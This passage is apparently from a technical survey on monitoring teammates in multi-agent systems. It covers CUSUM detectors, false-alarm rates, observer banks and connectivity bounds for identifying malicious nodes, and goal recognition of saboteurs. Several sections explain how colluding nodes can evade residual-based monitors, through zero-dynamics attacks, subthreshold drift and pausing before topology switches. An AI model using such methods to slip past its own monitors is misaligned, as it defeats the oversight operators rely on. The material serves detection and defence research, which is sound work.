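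The slack determines which attacks the observer can catch. An attack that lowers the average score by less than 0.5 standard deviations, here to no lower than about −2.7, makes the total drift down instead of up, so the observer flags it only by chance. *Many Steps into One*, a 2026 paper on memory in language-model agents, points out that most analyses of CUSUM with a wrong model of the change assume that the total still drifts upward. The textbook slack is half the shift one hopes to catch, but choosing it requires some idea of the attack.

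A poorly chosen slack can make detection much worse. In the Multiwalker game, Kazari and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.99 against random actions with a slack of 0.5. The AUC fell to 0.85 with no slack and to 0.55, barely better than guessing, with a slack of 1. They used slacks from 0.05 to 0.75 in their four games. Engineers who have only healthy episodes would find it hard to choose a value.

A windowed average sometimes does better than CUSUM. Against the slightly nudged actions, it reached an AUC of 0.70 in Multiwalker and 0.61 in Pistonball, compared with 0.67 and 0.58 for CUSUM.

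### The shortest possible delay

The theory of quickest change detection asks how soon any stopping rule could catch a change without raising false alarms too often. In the basic problem, observations come independently from a distribution f₀ until some unknown step and from another distribution f₁ afterwards. Page's original CUSUM adds log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) for each observation x, which is positive when x is more likely under f₁. The average amount it gains per step after the change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teammate with a short list of actions, this is

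D(f₁‖f₀) = Σₐ f₁(a) log( f₁(a)/f₀(a) ).

The divergence is 0 if attacked and normal behavior are identical, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. In the previous section's example of a forager next to food, a compromised agent that chooses among the five actions at random has a divergence of about 0.47.

Let γ be the mean number of steps between false alarms when nothing is wrong. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, for large γ, no stopping rule can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than

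log(γ) / D(f₁‖f₀),

and that CUSUM comes close to this limit. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal for any γ. "Worst-case" here covers both the step at which the change happens and everything the observer saw before it.

If the forager's situation never changed, catching the random agent would take about 15 steps at one false alarm per 1,000 steps and 29 at one per million, so making false alarms a thousand times rarer only about doubles the delay. Subtler attacks take much longer to detect. If the agent acts randomly half the time and honestly otherwise, the divergence falls to 0.13 and the delay at one false alarm per 1,000 steps rises to 54 steps, which is longer than many episodes.

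### Where the assumptions fail

The theory assumes that the observer knows f₁, but a team rarely knows how an attacker will behave. Xie and colleagues describe variants that use either the best-fitting change from a family of possible changes or a weighted average over the family. These usually take more computation, because the observer can't just update a single total. The detector for continuous actions doesn't need f₁ because it looks only for a shift in the average score, but it loses the optimality guarantee.

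Scores also depend on one another. An honest robot that stumbles may act oddly for several steps while it recovers, and CUSUM adds up the low scores as if each were independent evidence. In 1998, Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent data by conditioning each probability on everything seen so far. To use this extension, the observer would need to know how both honest and attacked behavior depend on the past. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are dependent, consider an optimal rule infeasible to derive, and use CUSUM because it works well in their tests.

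The theory fits better when the observations are independent. In *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025) study players who follow recommendations from a shared source, such as drivers using a map server, while an adversary tampers with the recommendations. Each round is a new random draw, and the players' actions don't affect the next draw. A generalized CUSUM is asymptotically optimal in this setting. Kazari et al. note that no comparable analysis exists for multi-agent reinforcement learning in general.

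Even independent scores can produce far more false alarms than expected from a textbook calculation. A first-order formula in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) gives a mean time between false alarms of roughly e^(ωh), where h is the threshold and ω depends on the slack and the shape of the distribution of honest scores. With bell-shaped scores and a slack of 0.5, ω is 1, and a threshold of 8 gives about 3,000 steps. But the walking robot's score has a long tail of low values, even if its actions follow the predicted Gaussian perfectly. This reduces ω to about 0.67 and the time between false alarms to about 210 steps. The formula leaves out constant factors, so the ratio between the two times is more reliable than the times themselves.

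#### Setting the threshold from healthy episodes

Engineers can avoid many of these problems by running the detector on healthy episodes and seeing how high the totals get. Dubey (2026) does this for language-model agents in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, using a one-sided CUSUM that tracks how unusual an agent's outputs and tool use are. The threshold is the level that only a chosen share of healthy episodes, such as 5%, ever exceeds. This accounts for dependence and skew automatically, because the healthy episodes have both.

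The threshold is valid only for the system that produced the episodes used to set it. When Dubey set the threshold using one language model and then monitored another on a matched task, the detector flagged 75% of healthy episodes and its AUC was 0.527. Recalibrating on the new model raised the AUC to 0.885.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) instead proposes a CUSUM whose threshold adjusts during operation to maintain a chosen alarm rate. But the update rule, as printed, raises the threshold after every step without an alarm and lowers it after an alarm, so the detector would eventually raise almost no alarms. Reversing the sign of the update would fix this, but a long attack could still raise the threshold until the detector no longer flagged the attack.

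### Measured delays

In MMM, the larger StarCraft II battle, Kazari and colleagues measured average delays of less than 10 steps with a false-positive rate close to zero, for both hijacked actions and altered observations. When the attack began at a random step in the first half of the episode, the average delay was about 20 steps or less, in episodes of up to 150 steps. The detector averaged its score over the whole episode, and the researchers attribute the extra delay for hijacked actions to the honest steps before the attack, which diluted the drop in the score.

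Detection took up a larger share of the episode in Tag, whose episodes last only 25 steps, partly because the predators' opening moves are unpredictable, so the scores from them provide little evidence.

These averages are shorter than they would be in a longer mission, because the delay for a missed attack is counted only until the episode ends. An undetected attack that begins at step 10 of a game of Tag adds a delay of only 15 steps, though it might have continued for hundreds if the game had been longer.

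The 2025 detector caught the most damaging attacks in fewer than five steps on average at a very low false-positive rate, and almost instantly in Multiwalker. In Tag, five steps is a fifth of an episode. Kazari and colleagues left missed attacks out of the average delay. This should make little difference for hijacked actions but more for the random actions in World Comm, which were much harder to detect.

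The treatment of misses can greatly change the measured delay. Itkin's tests count the tokens (words or word fragments) a language model produces between starting to make something up and the alarm. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens when they caught the start of a fabrication, but every detector missed more than two thirds of these starts. Counting the misses raised the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. Itkin attributes much of the gap to the learned score, which captured less than a quarter of the KL divergence available in the data.

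A detector also needs enough time to gather evidence. In a set of 1,882 language-model agent runs from another project, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of starting to go wrong. Dubey's detector ranked the runs fairly well, with an AUC of 0.745, but caught only 4.8% of the failures when the threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of healthy runs.

### Many chances for a false alarm

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret unless it is stated as per step or per episode. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 70% of clean 120-step episodes. Keeping the rate at 1% per episode would require a rate of about 0.01% per step.

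Flags tend to cluster, which somewhat reduces the share of episodes that contain one. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe meant to catch language-model agents as they give in to a request to leak information. With a 5% chance of a flag at each call to the model, about 69% of episodes would contain a flag if the calls were independent, but the measured figure was 59%. That is still far too many if a single flag halts an episode.

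The number of observers has a similar effect. In a team of ten where everyone watches everyone else, there are 90 observer-teammate pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of a false alarm per episode and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Correlated errors would usually lower this chance, since several observers may misread the same odd but innocent move. In their tests, Kazari and colleagues designate one agent as the potential victim and let the others watch it, which involves only nine pairs in a team of ten, but a deployed team wouldn't know which agent to watch.

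The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error evenly among the pairs. Allowing each pair a false-positive rate of 1%/90, or about 0.011%, keeps the team's total at or below 1%, whether or not the errors are independent. The delay bound suggests that the extra delay is tolerable. Making false alarms 90 times rarer adds log(90)/D steps, which is about 10 for the forager that acts at random, but 35 for the one that does so half the time.

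Gauthier and colleagues build such a correction into a test for whether players in a repeated game are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them could gain by changing strategy alone. For every player and every alternative action, the monitor keeps an imaginary stake that grows whenever that action would have given the player a higher payoff. If the players are in equilibrium, the chance that a given stake ever grows by a factor of b is at most 1/b, however long the game lasts. Ten players with five actions each require 50 stakes, so keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5% requires a threshold of 50/0.05 = 1,000. The test requires the payoffs of every alternative action, and it detects players who act against their own interests, which isn't the same as harming a team.

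A looser guarantee limits the expected share of flags that are false, instead of the chance of any false flag. A detector using it raises its first flag at least as early as one using the stricter guarantee. This may suit a large team that can investigate a few innocent members, but not one that automatically removes anyone it flags.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose that one episode in 1,000 is attacked, and that a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 episodes, the expected results are:

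| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked episodes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean episodes | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, about 9%, are correct. Catching every attack would barely change this share. To make half the flags correct, the engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.095%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about computer networks, concluding that false alarms are the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

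A detector with a good AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its flags would be correct if 2% of runs were attacked, and only 0.4% if 0.1% of runs were attacked. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. Another detector, based on word frequencies, had an AUC of 0.999, and more than half its flags would be correct at the 2% attack rate.

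Test sets often contain a far higher share of failures than a real system would. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the pooled runs had failed, so at least 97% of the flags were correct. The same detector, catching 63% of failures at a 10% false-positive rate, would be correct in 25% of its flags if one run in 20 failed and in 6% if one in 100 did. The paper recommends choosing the threshold according to how many alerts the operators can handle. A team that runs 10,000 episodes a day with a 1% false-positive rate would have to check about 100 false flags daily or act on them unchecked.

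## Finding misbehaving nodes in networked control systems

In control engineering, an observer often doesn't have to learn how a healthy teammate behaves, because engineers wrote the rule the teammate follows. In a consensus network, a common design, each agent, or node, holds a number and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of its neighbors' numbers until all the nodes agree. Vehicles can use such a network to settle on a common velocity, and wireless sensors can use one to synchronize their clocks. Suppose a node should report the plain average of its three neighbors' values, which are 4, 6 and 8. If it reports 7.5 instead of 6, the difference, called the residual, is 1.5. If all the values are exact, this residual alone proves that the node broke its rule.

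Plain averaging has no protection against a misbehaving node. *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo, 2010) shows that a single agent can pull the whole network to any value by ignoring its neighbors and reporting that value at every step.

### Reconstructing hidden values

Now suppose the observer sees the neighbors that hold 4 and 6 but not the third. A report of 7.5 could be false, or the hidden neighbor could hold 12.5, since (4 + 6 + 12.5)/3 = 7.5. The observer can't tell which from one report. But the hidden neighbor also follows a known rule and influences other nodes, so the observer can check the next few steps for the effects that a value of 12.5 would have.

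To do this systematically, engineers write the network as

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), with y(t) = Cx(t).

The vector x(t) lists every node's value at step t, and A holds the averaging weights. The observer sees only y(t), the values that C picks out. Misbehavior is the unknown input u(t), the amount each suspect adds to the value its rule prescribes, and B assigns each amount to the right node. An honest node's input is always zero. The model covers any misbehavior, because any wrong value equals the right value plus some error. It also covers a broken link, but treats the receiving node as the one misbehaving. For example, if the link from node 3 to node 5 garbles a message, node 5 computes a wrong value and counts as misbehaving, even though the link is at fault.

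A state observer is a running simulation of the network that corrects itself using the values the observing agent can see:

x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + L( y(t) − Cx̂(t) ).

Here x̂(t) is the estimate of every value, including the hidden ones, and the difference in parentheses is the residual. The matrix L determines how strongly the residual corrects the estimate. Subtracting this equation from the network's own gives the estimation error e = x − x̂:

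e(t+1) = (A − LC)e(t) + Bu(t).

If no node misbehaves, the last term is zero, and a suitable L shrinks the error to zero from any starting guess. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a suitable L exists for every node in a consensus network. Once the initial error has decayed to zero, any nonzero residual means some node is misbehaving. The residual doesn't identify which one, because an input at one node spreads through A to the rest.

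### One observer for each suspect

To find the misbehaving node, an agent can run a bank of unknown-input observers, each insensitive to one suspect. The simplest case is a suspect whose value the agent can see. If the suspect is node 6, its observer accepts whatever value node 6 reports instead of predicting it, and checks whether the other nodes respond correctly. Node 6 can then report anything without disturbing the estimate, but errors at other nodes still produce a residual. The estimate includes a term Hy(t) computed directly from the measurements, and engineers choose H so that (I − HC)b = 0, where b is the suspect's column of B.

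Shames, Teixeira and colleagues (2011), in *Distributed fault detection for interconnected second-order systems*, proved that engineers can build such banks for networks whose nodes have both a position and a velocity. This describes robots in formation, and also power grids, where phase angle and frequency play the same roles. In a simulated grid with nine buses (the junctions where power lines meet), bus 7 watches its neighbors, buses 5, 6 and 8. In theory, the residuals should form these patterns:

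| Faulty bus | Observer insensitive to 5 | Observer insensitive to 6 | Observer insensitive to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Near zero | Large | Large |
| 6 | Large | Near zero | Large |
| 8 | Large | Large | Near zero |

When bus 6 developed a fault two seconds into the simulation, bus 7 identified it despite measurement noise. If two buses failed at once, all three residuals would be large, so bus 7 could detect a problem but not locate it. Locating the faults would require more observers, each insensitive to faults at a pair of possibly faulty buses.

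The agent also has to measure the right quantities. To detect a sudden change in a bus's power, which acts on that bus's frequency, bus 7 has to measure both its neighbors' phase angles and their frequencies. Shames and colleagues prove that no unknown-input observer can handle this fault if bus 7 measures only the phase angles. Measuring only the frequencies doesn't work either, because shifting every phase angle by the same amount changes no frequency, so the angles can't be recovered.

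Pasqualetti and colleagues extend the method to k misbehaving agents. For every set of k + 1 suspects, the monitoring agent designs filters that each respond to one member of the set and ignore the other k. When a set contains all the misbehaving agents and one well-behaved agent, the well-behaved agent's residual falls to zero, and the monitoring agent rules it out. The suspects that remain after all sets have been checked are the misbehaving agents. In an eight-node example, agents 3 and 7 injected random signals. Agent 1 checked all 35 sets of three suspects and used the set {3, 4, 7} to rule out agent 4.

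### How well connected the network must be

No filter can identify the misbehaving node if misbehavior by a different node could produce exactly the same observations. Whether this can happen depends on the network's connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose removal would cut some remaining nodes off from others. Connectivity also equals the number of routes, sharing no intermediate nodes, that are guaranteed to exist between any two unlinked nodes.

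Sundaram and Hadjicostis (2008), in *Distributed Function Calculation via Linear Iterations in the Presence of Malicious Agents*, give an example with four nodes in a square. Nodes 2 and 3 are each linked to node 1 and to node 4, so removing them both separates node 1 from node 4, and the connectivity is 2. Each node updates its value to a weighted sum, which need not be an average. Node 1 knows the weights but can't see node 4's value. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 start at 3, −1 and 2, and one step later node 2 reports −1 and node 3 reports 21. Node 1 can explain these reports in two ways:

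| | If node 4 started at 1 | If node 4 started at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value for node 2 | 11 | −1 |
| Correct value for node 3 | 21 | 12 |
| Culprit | Node 2 | Node 3 |

Node 4 actually started at 1, and node 2 is misbehaving. If node 2 alternately adds −12 and 12 to its correct values, node 1 can never determine which explanation is true. Node 1 has only two sources of information about node 4's value, and no third source to resolve the conflict between them.

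Sundaram and Hadjicostis prove that if the connectivity is 2k or less, some group of k malicious nodes can deceive some observer in this way, whatever the weights. In the second part of their paper, they prove that with a connectivity of 2k + 1 and almost any choice of weights, every node can recover all the starting values within as many steps as there are nodes. Malicious nodes can block at most k of the 2k + 1 routes, so most routes are unaffected. In a five-node example with a connectivity of 3, node 1 made an error of −8 in the first step. After two steps, node 3 tested each node as the sole suspect, found that node 1 fitted, and worked out the value of the one node it couldn't see.

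The journal version, *Distributed function calculation via linear iterative strategies* (2011), states the condition separately for each observer. An observer needs 2k + 1 separate routes from every node that isn't its neighbor, so poor connectivity in one part of the network doesn't necessarily prevent observers elsewhere from identifying misbehaving nodes.

Pasqualetti and colleagues also arrive at a connectivity of 2k + 1 for identifying k malicious agents that may collude, and show that k + 1 is enough for k faulty agents that don't. The square is therefore well enough connected to identify one faulty node. If node 2 were merely broken, node 1 would still have two explanations after the first step. But node 3 would remain a suspect only if node 2's errors kept the same size and alternated in sign, which a random fault would almost never do. A connectivity of only k would not be enough,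 because k nodes could then separate the observer from part of the network. Everything from that part would reach the observer through those nodes, so they could have caused any fault that seemed to come from there.

The k + 1 result is weaker than it seems. Pasqualetti and colleagues define agents as malicious if an observer can't distinguish their inputs from those of some other set of suspects, and as faulty otherwise. They prove that, for almost any weights, every set of k agents has some inputs that an observer can identify. This doesn't guarantee that the observer can identify every accidental fault. They argue that the exceptions are so specific that only deliberate attackers would produce them. This is plausible for random noise, but less so for two identical machines that fail in the same way.

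Both sets of results also assume that a node sends the same value to all its neighbors. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) calls misbehaving nodes that obey this restriction malicious but not Byzantine. A Byzantine node can send each neighbor a different value, and agreement is then possible only if Byzantine nodes also make up less than a third of the network.

Isolating misbehaving agents reduces a network's connectivity. *A Unified Attack Detection Strategy for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that the more agents a network may have to isolate, the more spare links it needs. The paper's detector therefore flags only behavior that would disrupt the network's progress toward agreement, and ignores false messages too small and brief to do so.

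### Misbehavior that leaves every residual at zero

Colluding nodes can sometimes hide that anything is wrong. Suppose each node in the square now averages its own value with those of its two neighbors. Node 4 starts at 4, but nodes 2 and 3 collude to make it look to node 1 as if node 4 started at 10. Node 4's value makes up a third of each of their averages, so they each add (10 − 4)/3 = 2 at the first step. The gap between node 4's real value and the fake one shrinks to a third of its size at every step, so they add 2/3 next, then 2/9, and so on.

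Node 1 observes exactly what it would in an honest network where node 4 had started at 10, so every residual it can compute is zero. Node 4 is also misled, because its observations fit an honest network where node 1 started 6 higher than it actually did. The network settles on a value 1.5 too high.

Control engineers call such hidden motions zero dynamics. A hidden motion that changes by a factor z at each step exists if there is a nonzero deviation x₀ and an input g for which

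zx₀ = Ax₀ + Bg and Cx₀ = 0.

When the attackers inject zᵗg, the network deviates by zᵗx₀, but the observer's measurements don't change. In the square, z is 1/3, so the deviation fades, although it permanently shifts the final value. In an example from Pasqualetti and colleagues, two malicious agents can use z = 2, so the hidden deviation doubles at every step. In another of their networks, two agents can inject any equal and opposite signals, which cancel out before they reach the observer.

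In a network with connectivity k, some group of k agents can always hide from some observer. Detecting k malicious agents therefore requires a connectivity of k + 1, while identifying them requires 2k + 1. Prior knowledge can help. For example, if the team knows that no node could have started at 10, node 1 can reject the false history. And if all the vehicles in a formation already agree on a velocity, no single vehicle can change it without being detectable.

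Sending test signals through the network doesn't help a monitor detect more attacks. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) proves that an attack is undetectable if and only if it excites only the zero dynamics, and that this remains true when the monitor injects signals. In a linear network, the effects of the attack and the test signal add up, so the attacker doesn't need to know the test signal to stay undetected.

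Changing the network can help, because the hidden motions depend on A. In a simulation in *Novel Defense Strategy Against Zero-Dynamics Attack in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), an attack stayed hidden while the network switched between two patterns of links. Adding a third pattern exposed it from one agent's output, even though every agent was misbehaving. An attacker that knows about the switching could pause before each switch and resume with an updated attack. *Detectability of Intermittent Zero-Dynamics Attack in Networked Control Systems* (Mao, Jafarnejadsani and colleagues, 2019) works out which link patterns and monitored agents would still reveal this kind of attack. Another option, described in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026), is to attach an extra subsystem whose dynamics the attacker doesn't know, but this works only while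 those dynamics stay secret.

### Noise, wrong weights and large networks

The connectivity theorems assume exact measurements. With noise, even a healthy node's residual is rarely zero, so the observer needs a threshold. As *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) notes, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attack do more damage. Suppose a node in the averaging square adds 0.05 at every step, too little to cross the threshold. The network's average rises by 0.0125 per step, or 12.5 after 1,000 steps. CUSUM with a small enough slack could catch this attack, because the errors are always in the same direction. According to *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a cleverer attacker can destabilize some observers, making their estimates drift ever further from the truth, while keeping the residual within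 its normal range.

Noise also weakens the guarantee that identification works for almost any weights. The theorems show that different misbehaving nodes will produce different observations, but the difference may be smaller than the noise.

*Resilient Tracking with Strongly Malicious Agents* (2026) works with noisy observations and doesn't limit how many neighbors may be malicious. Its agents track a changing signal, and each one cuts its links to neighbors whose reports are too unlikely. The chance of correctly identifying the honest neighbors approaches 1 exponentially fast. The method probably doesn't need a connectivity condition because the agents also sense the signal themselves. It is vulnerable to brief, intense attacks because it accumulates evidence over time.

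Errors in the model can make honest nodes appear to misbehave. If the node from the start of this section actually gives its neighbors weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, it will correctly report 6.2 when their values are 4, 6 and 8. An observer that assumes equal weights will expect 6 and calculate a residual of 0.2. *Distributed Fault Detection and Isolation Resilient to Network Model Uncertainties* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2014) studies how to isolate faults in large networks when the model is uncertain.

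Engineers can also design observers to ignore a harmless unknown input instead of a suspect. In *Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* (2026), some power sources in a small grid are affected by an outside input they can't measure. Their observers are insensitive to this input, so it doesn't set off the alarm for falsified voltage and current readings.

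In large networks, the number of filters becomes a problem. With 100 nodes and up to three misbehaving, each agent would have to consider about 3.8 million sets of four suspected nodes and update the filters for all of them at every step. It would also need every weight in the network. Pasqualetti and colleagues offer a less demanding approximation for networks of weakly linked groups. Each agent monitors only its own group and treats the links to other groups as a small disturbance.

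They tested this on a network of three groups with one misbehaving agent in each. When the links between groups had weights of 0.01 or less, agents could identify the misbehaving agent in their own group after five steps, provided it added or subtracted between 0.1 and 3 at each step. Smaller errors could be hard to distinguish from the effects of the links between groups, which the method ignores. Those effects also build up over time, so the method works only for a limited period.

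Another way to handle a large network is to divide the estimation among its nodes. In *Distributed Unknown Input Observer Design with Relaxed Conditions*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) have each node reconstruct the part of the state that nearby unknown inputs don't affect, then combine its estimate with those of other nodes. They demonstrate the method on a platoon of vehicles. A compromised vehicle might also send false estimates, though, so a team using this method for security would need a way to check them.

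*Distributed Fault Detection for Interconnected Large-Scale Systems* calculates a limit on how much each subsystem's residual should vary, accounting for uncertainty in its neighbors' estimates. This limit gives each subsystem its own threshold and a maximum false-alarm rate.

### Replacing the known model with a learned one

When engineers don't know the dynamics, they can estimate them from data. *Distributed Data-driven Unknown-input Observers for State Estimation* (2024) applies this idea to observers like those above. Neural networks can represent more complicated behavior. Bossens and colleagues describe a method that trains neural networks on sensor and motor data from robots with known faults, then compares other robots' behavior with what the networks learned. Its tests involved only a leader and a follower, so it is unclear how well it would work in a larger team.

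*CP-Guard+* (2025) uses a learned residual for vehicles that share what their sensors detect. Each vehicle's neural network turns its sensor data into a map of numerical features. The observer subtracts a teammate's map from its own, and a classifier trained on labeled examples decides whether the difference looks malicious. The method needs no equations for how the vehicles move, but unlike an observer bank, it needs examples of attacks. It also relies on honest vehicles producing similar maps. Their maps would differ when a teammate can see something the observer can't, such as a pedestrian behind a truck, which is when the teammate is most useful.

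*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) examines false measurements in power grids that still obey the grid's physical equations. When the model of the grid is uncertain, a detector can instead learn which measurements belong together, but it still can't detect false measurements that fit together as real ones would. The paper attributes this limit to the geometry of the possible measurements, so it applies to any detector that relies on residuals, the differences between actual and expected measurements.

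## Inferring whether a teammate is pursuing a hostile goal

A residual can prove that a node broke its rule, but not what the node was trying to achieve, if anything. Goal recognition is the attempt to infer an agent's goal from its actions. An observer using it asks whether a teammate's actions are better explained by wanting the team to succeed or wanting it to fail.

In the foraging game, suppose a heavy food item lies in a corner of the grid, where foragers can load it only from the two cells beside it. Loading it takes two strong foragers, so a weak forager standing in one of those cells keeps the team from getting the food. Honest foragers often pass through such cells, so a predictor trained on healthy episodes may score the move as normal. A forager walking in circles would get a much worse normality score, though it obstructs nobody.

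*Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2014) calls behavior anomalous if no plan in a library of normal plans explains it, and suspicious if it matches a plan known to be harmful. The paper's anomaly detector wrongly flagged about 2.4% of normal tracks from a commercial camera system. In another test, after learning from 18 tracks, it flagged someone for turning around, which was unusual there but not in itself hostile. To recognize suspicious behavior, an observer needs some idea of what a hostile agent would do.

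### Planning in reverse

People often infer one another's goals from their actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models this with an observer who assumes that an agent plans approximately rationally to achieve its goals, given its beliefs about the world, and who uses Bayes' rule to infer those goals from its actions. The agent's beliefs matter because a forager standing in a cell its partners need may not know that they need it.

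*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applies inverse planning to social goals, such as helping or hindering another agent that is trying to climb a hill or open a box. The observer has to consider both agents' goals, because standing in a grid cell hinders a partner only if the partner wants to use it.

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, do the calculation with ordinary planning software, which searches for the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches a goal. For each goal G that the agent might have, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference in cost is

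Δ(G, O) = cost of G with O − cost of G without O.

A positive difference means that the observed actions are a detour on the way to G. A negative one means that avoiding them would be the detour. Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent's chance of choosing a plan falls exponentially with the plan's cost, which gives the likelihood

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)).

The constant β represents how reliably the agent prefers efficient plans. The observer doesn't have to see every action, because a plan counts as including O if it contains the observed actions in the same order, even with other actions in between.

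Suppose the weak forager steps into the cell beside the heavy food. If it wants to help, it should be heading for lighter food elsewhere. The table shows hypothetical plan lengths in steps, with β = 1.

| Goal | Cheapest plan using the cell | Cheapest plan avoiding it | Difference | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 8 | 6 | +2 | 0.119 |
| Sabotage | 4 | 7 | −3 | 0.953 |

If the observer believed beforehand that 1% of teammates were saboteurs, Bayes' rule gives

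P(sabotage | O) = (0.01 × 0.953) / (0.01 × 0.953 + 0.99 × 0.119) ≈ 7.5%.

A saboteur is eight times as likely as a helper to make the move, but the forager is still probably innocent because saboteurs are rare. Most flags are false for the same reason when attacks are rare.

If the forager lingers until its detour from any helpful plan reaches five steps, the probability of sabotage rises to 59%. A closer fit with sabotage would have made little difference, because the likelihood of the behavior given sabotage is already 0.953 and can't exceed 1. Stronger evidence of sabotage therefore has to come mainly from behavior that helpful plans explain poorly.

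The result also depends heavily on β. With the original differences of +2 and −3, the probability of sabotage is about 3% if β is 0.5 and about 36% if β is 2. A team would have to estimate β from how efficiently its honest members behave.

A recognizer can infer the wrong goal if it compares the total costs of plans instead of how much each plan exceeds the lowest-cost plan for the same goal. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) describes this problem in an earlier recognizer that looked for the lowest-cost plan consistent with the observations, whatever its goal. Suppose cost is the number of steps. Helping normally takes 5 steps, but the shortest helping plan that fits the observations takes 8, while the only sabotage plan takes 9 and also fits. The earlier recognizer would choose helping because 8 is less than 9, even though a helper would have taken three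 unnecessary steps and a saboteur none.

#### Accuracy and assumptions

Ramírez and Geffner tested their goal recognizer on six kinds of problem. In each test, they generated actions from a hidden goal and checked whether the recognizer ranked that goal first. On intrusion-detection problems with 15 possible goals, the hidden goal was always first or tied for first, even when the recognizer was given only a tenth of the actions. An average of 1.8 goals shared first place at that point. When the recognizer was given half of the actions, only the hidden goal ranked first.

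A task with 20 possible goals, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, was harder. With a tenth of the actions visible, an average of six goals tied for first, and the calculation took about 20 minutes on the computers of the time. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but the hidden goal was never among its top-ranked goals. The planner has to solve two problems for every goal, so checking a long list of possible sabotages would take a lot of computing time.

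In every test, the hidden goal was on the recognizer's list. If a saboteur had an unlisted goal, the recognizer would still assign a probability to each listed goal, and it might rank helping highest because no other listed goal fits better. The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the observer knows the full starting situation.

The likelihood formula considers only the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions and the most efficient plan that doesn't. If a helper has four equally efficient plans and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of 50%, although 25% would be more accurate. This makes unusual actions look more helpful than they should.

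*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) points out that a recognizer based on plan costs assumes every goal can still be reached, so it can't account for mistakes that lead to irreversible failure. A robot that drops its only key down a drain may have been trying to open the door for its teammates, but the recognizer can't infer that goal because no plan for opening the door remains.

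### Looking for disagreement within the team

An observer that can't list the possible hostile goals may still know the team's own plans. Kaminka and Tambe use these plans for socially attentive monitoring, which checks whether all the members are carrying out the same team plan. For example, the pilots in their helicopter team should all switch from flying the route to waiting when they reach the waypoint.

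The observer lists every plan that would explain each teammate's visible actions. A pilot that has landed may be waiting at the waypoint or obeying an order to halt. The scout flies forward under both the route plan and the waiting plan, so its flight doesn't show which it is following. The observer must then choose among several possible states of the team, some of which involve a disagreement.

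Kaminka and Tambe compared two ways of choosing. One assumes as much agreement as the observations allow, and the other assumes as little as possible. They tested both on all eight combinations of the three pilots noticing or missing the waypoint, with one of the two attackers as the observer. The pilots were following different plans in six of the combinations.

| Assumption | Disagreements detected | False alarms |
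|---|---|---|
| As much agreement as possible | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| As little agreement as possible | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

If the observer's list of possible plans always includes the one a teammate is really following, assuming that teammates agree provably never causes a false alarm, and assuming that they disagree provably never misses a failure. No fixed rule based only on the amount of agreement can both avoid every false alarm and catch every failure, because the same observations can arise whether or not the teammate has switched plans. An observer can run both rules and ask its teammates for confirmation only when the results conflict, which happened in four of the eight cases.

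The team can detect more disagreements if every member watches the others. The scout, assuming as much agreement as possible, detected both disagreements that the attacker had missed. Kaminka and Tambe prove that a team can detect every disagreement without false alarms if, for any two of its plans, at least one member would behave visibly differently under each, and all the others watch that member.

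This guarantee is much weaker against a hostile teammate. In one of the two cases that the attacker missed, the scout had failed to notice the waypoint and was still flying the route. The attackers had landed and expected the scout to fly forward, so they saw nothing wrong. Only the scout could see the mismatch, so detection depended on the scout reporting it, which a compromised scout might not do.

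This kind of monitoring also can't detect a failure that all the members share. When all three pilots missed the waypoint, they were in full agreement and kept flying.

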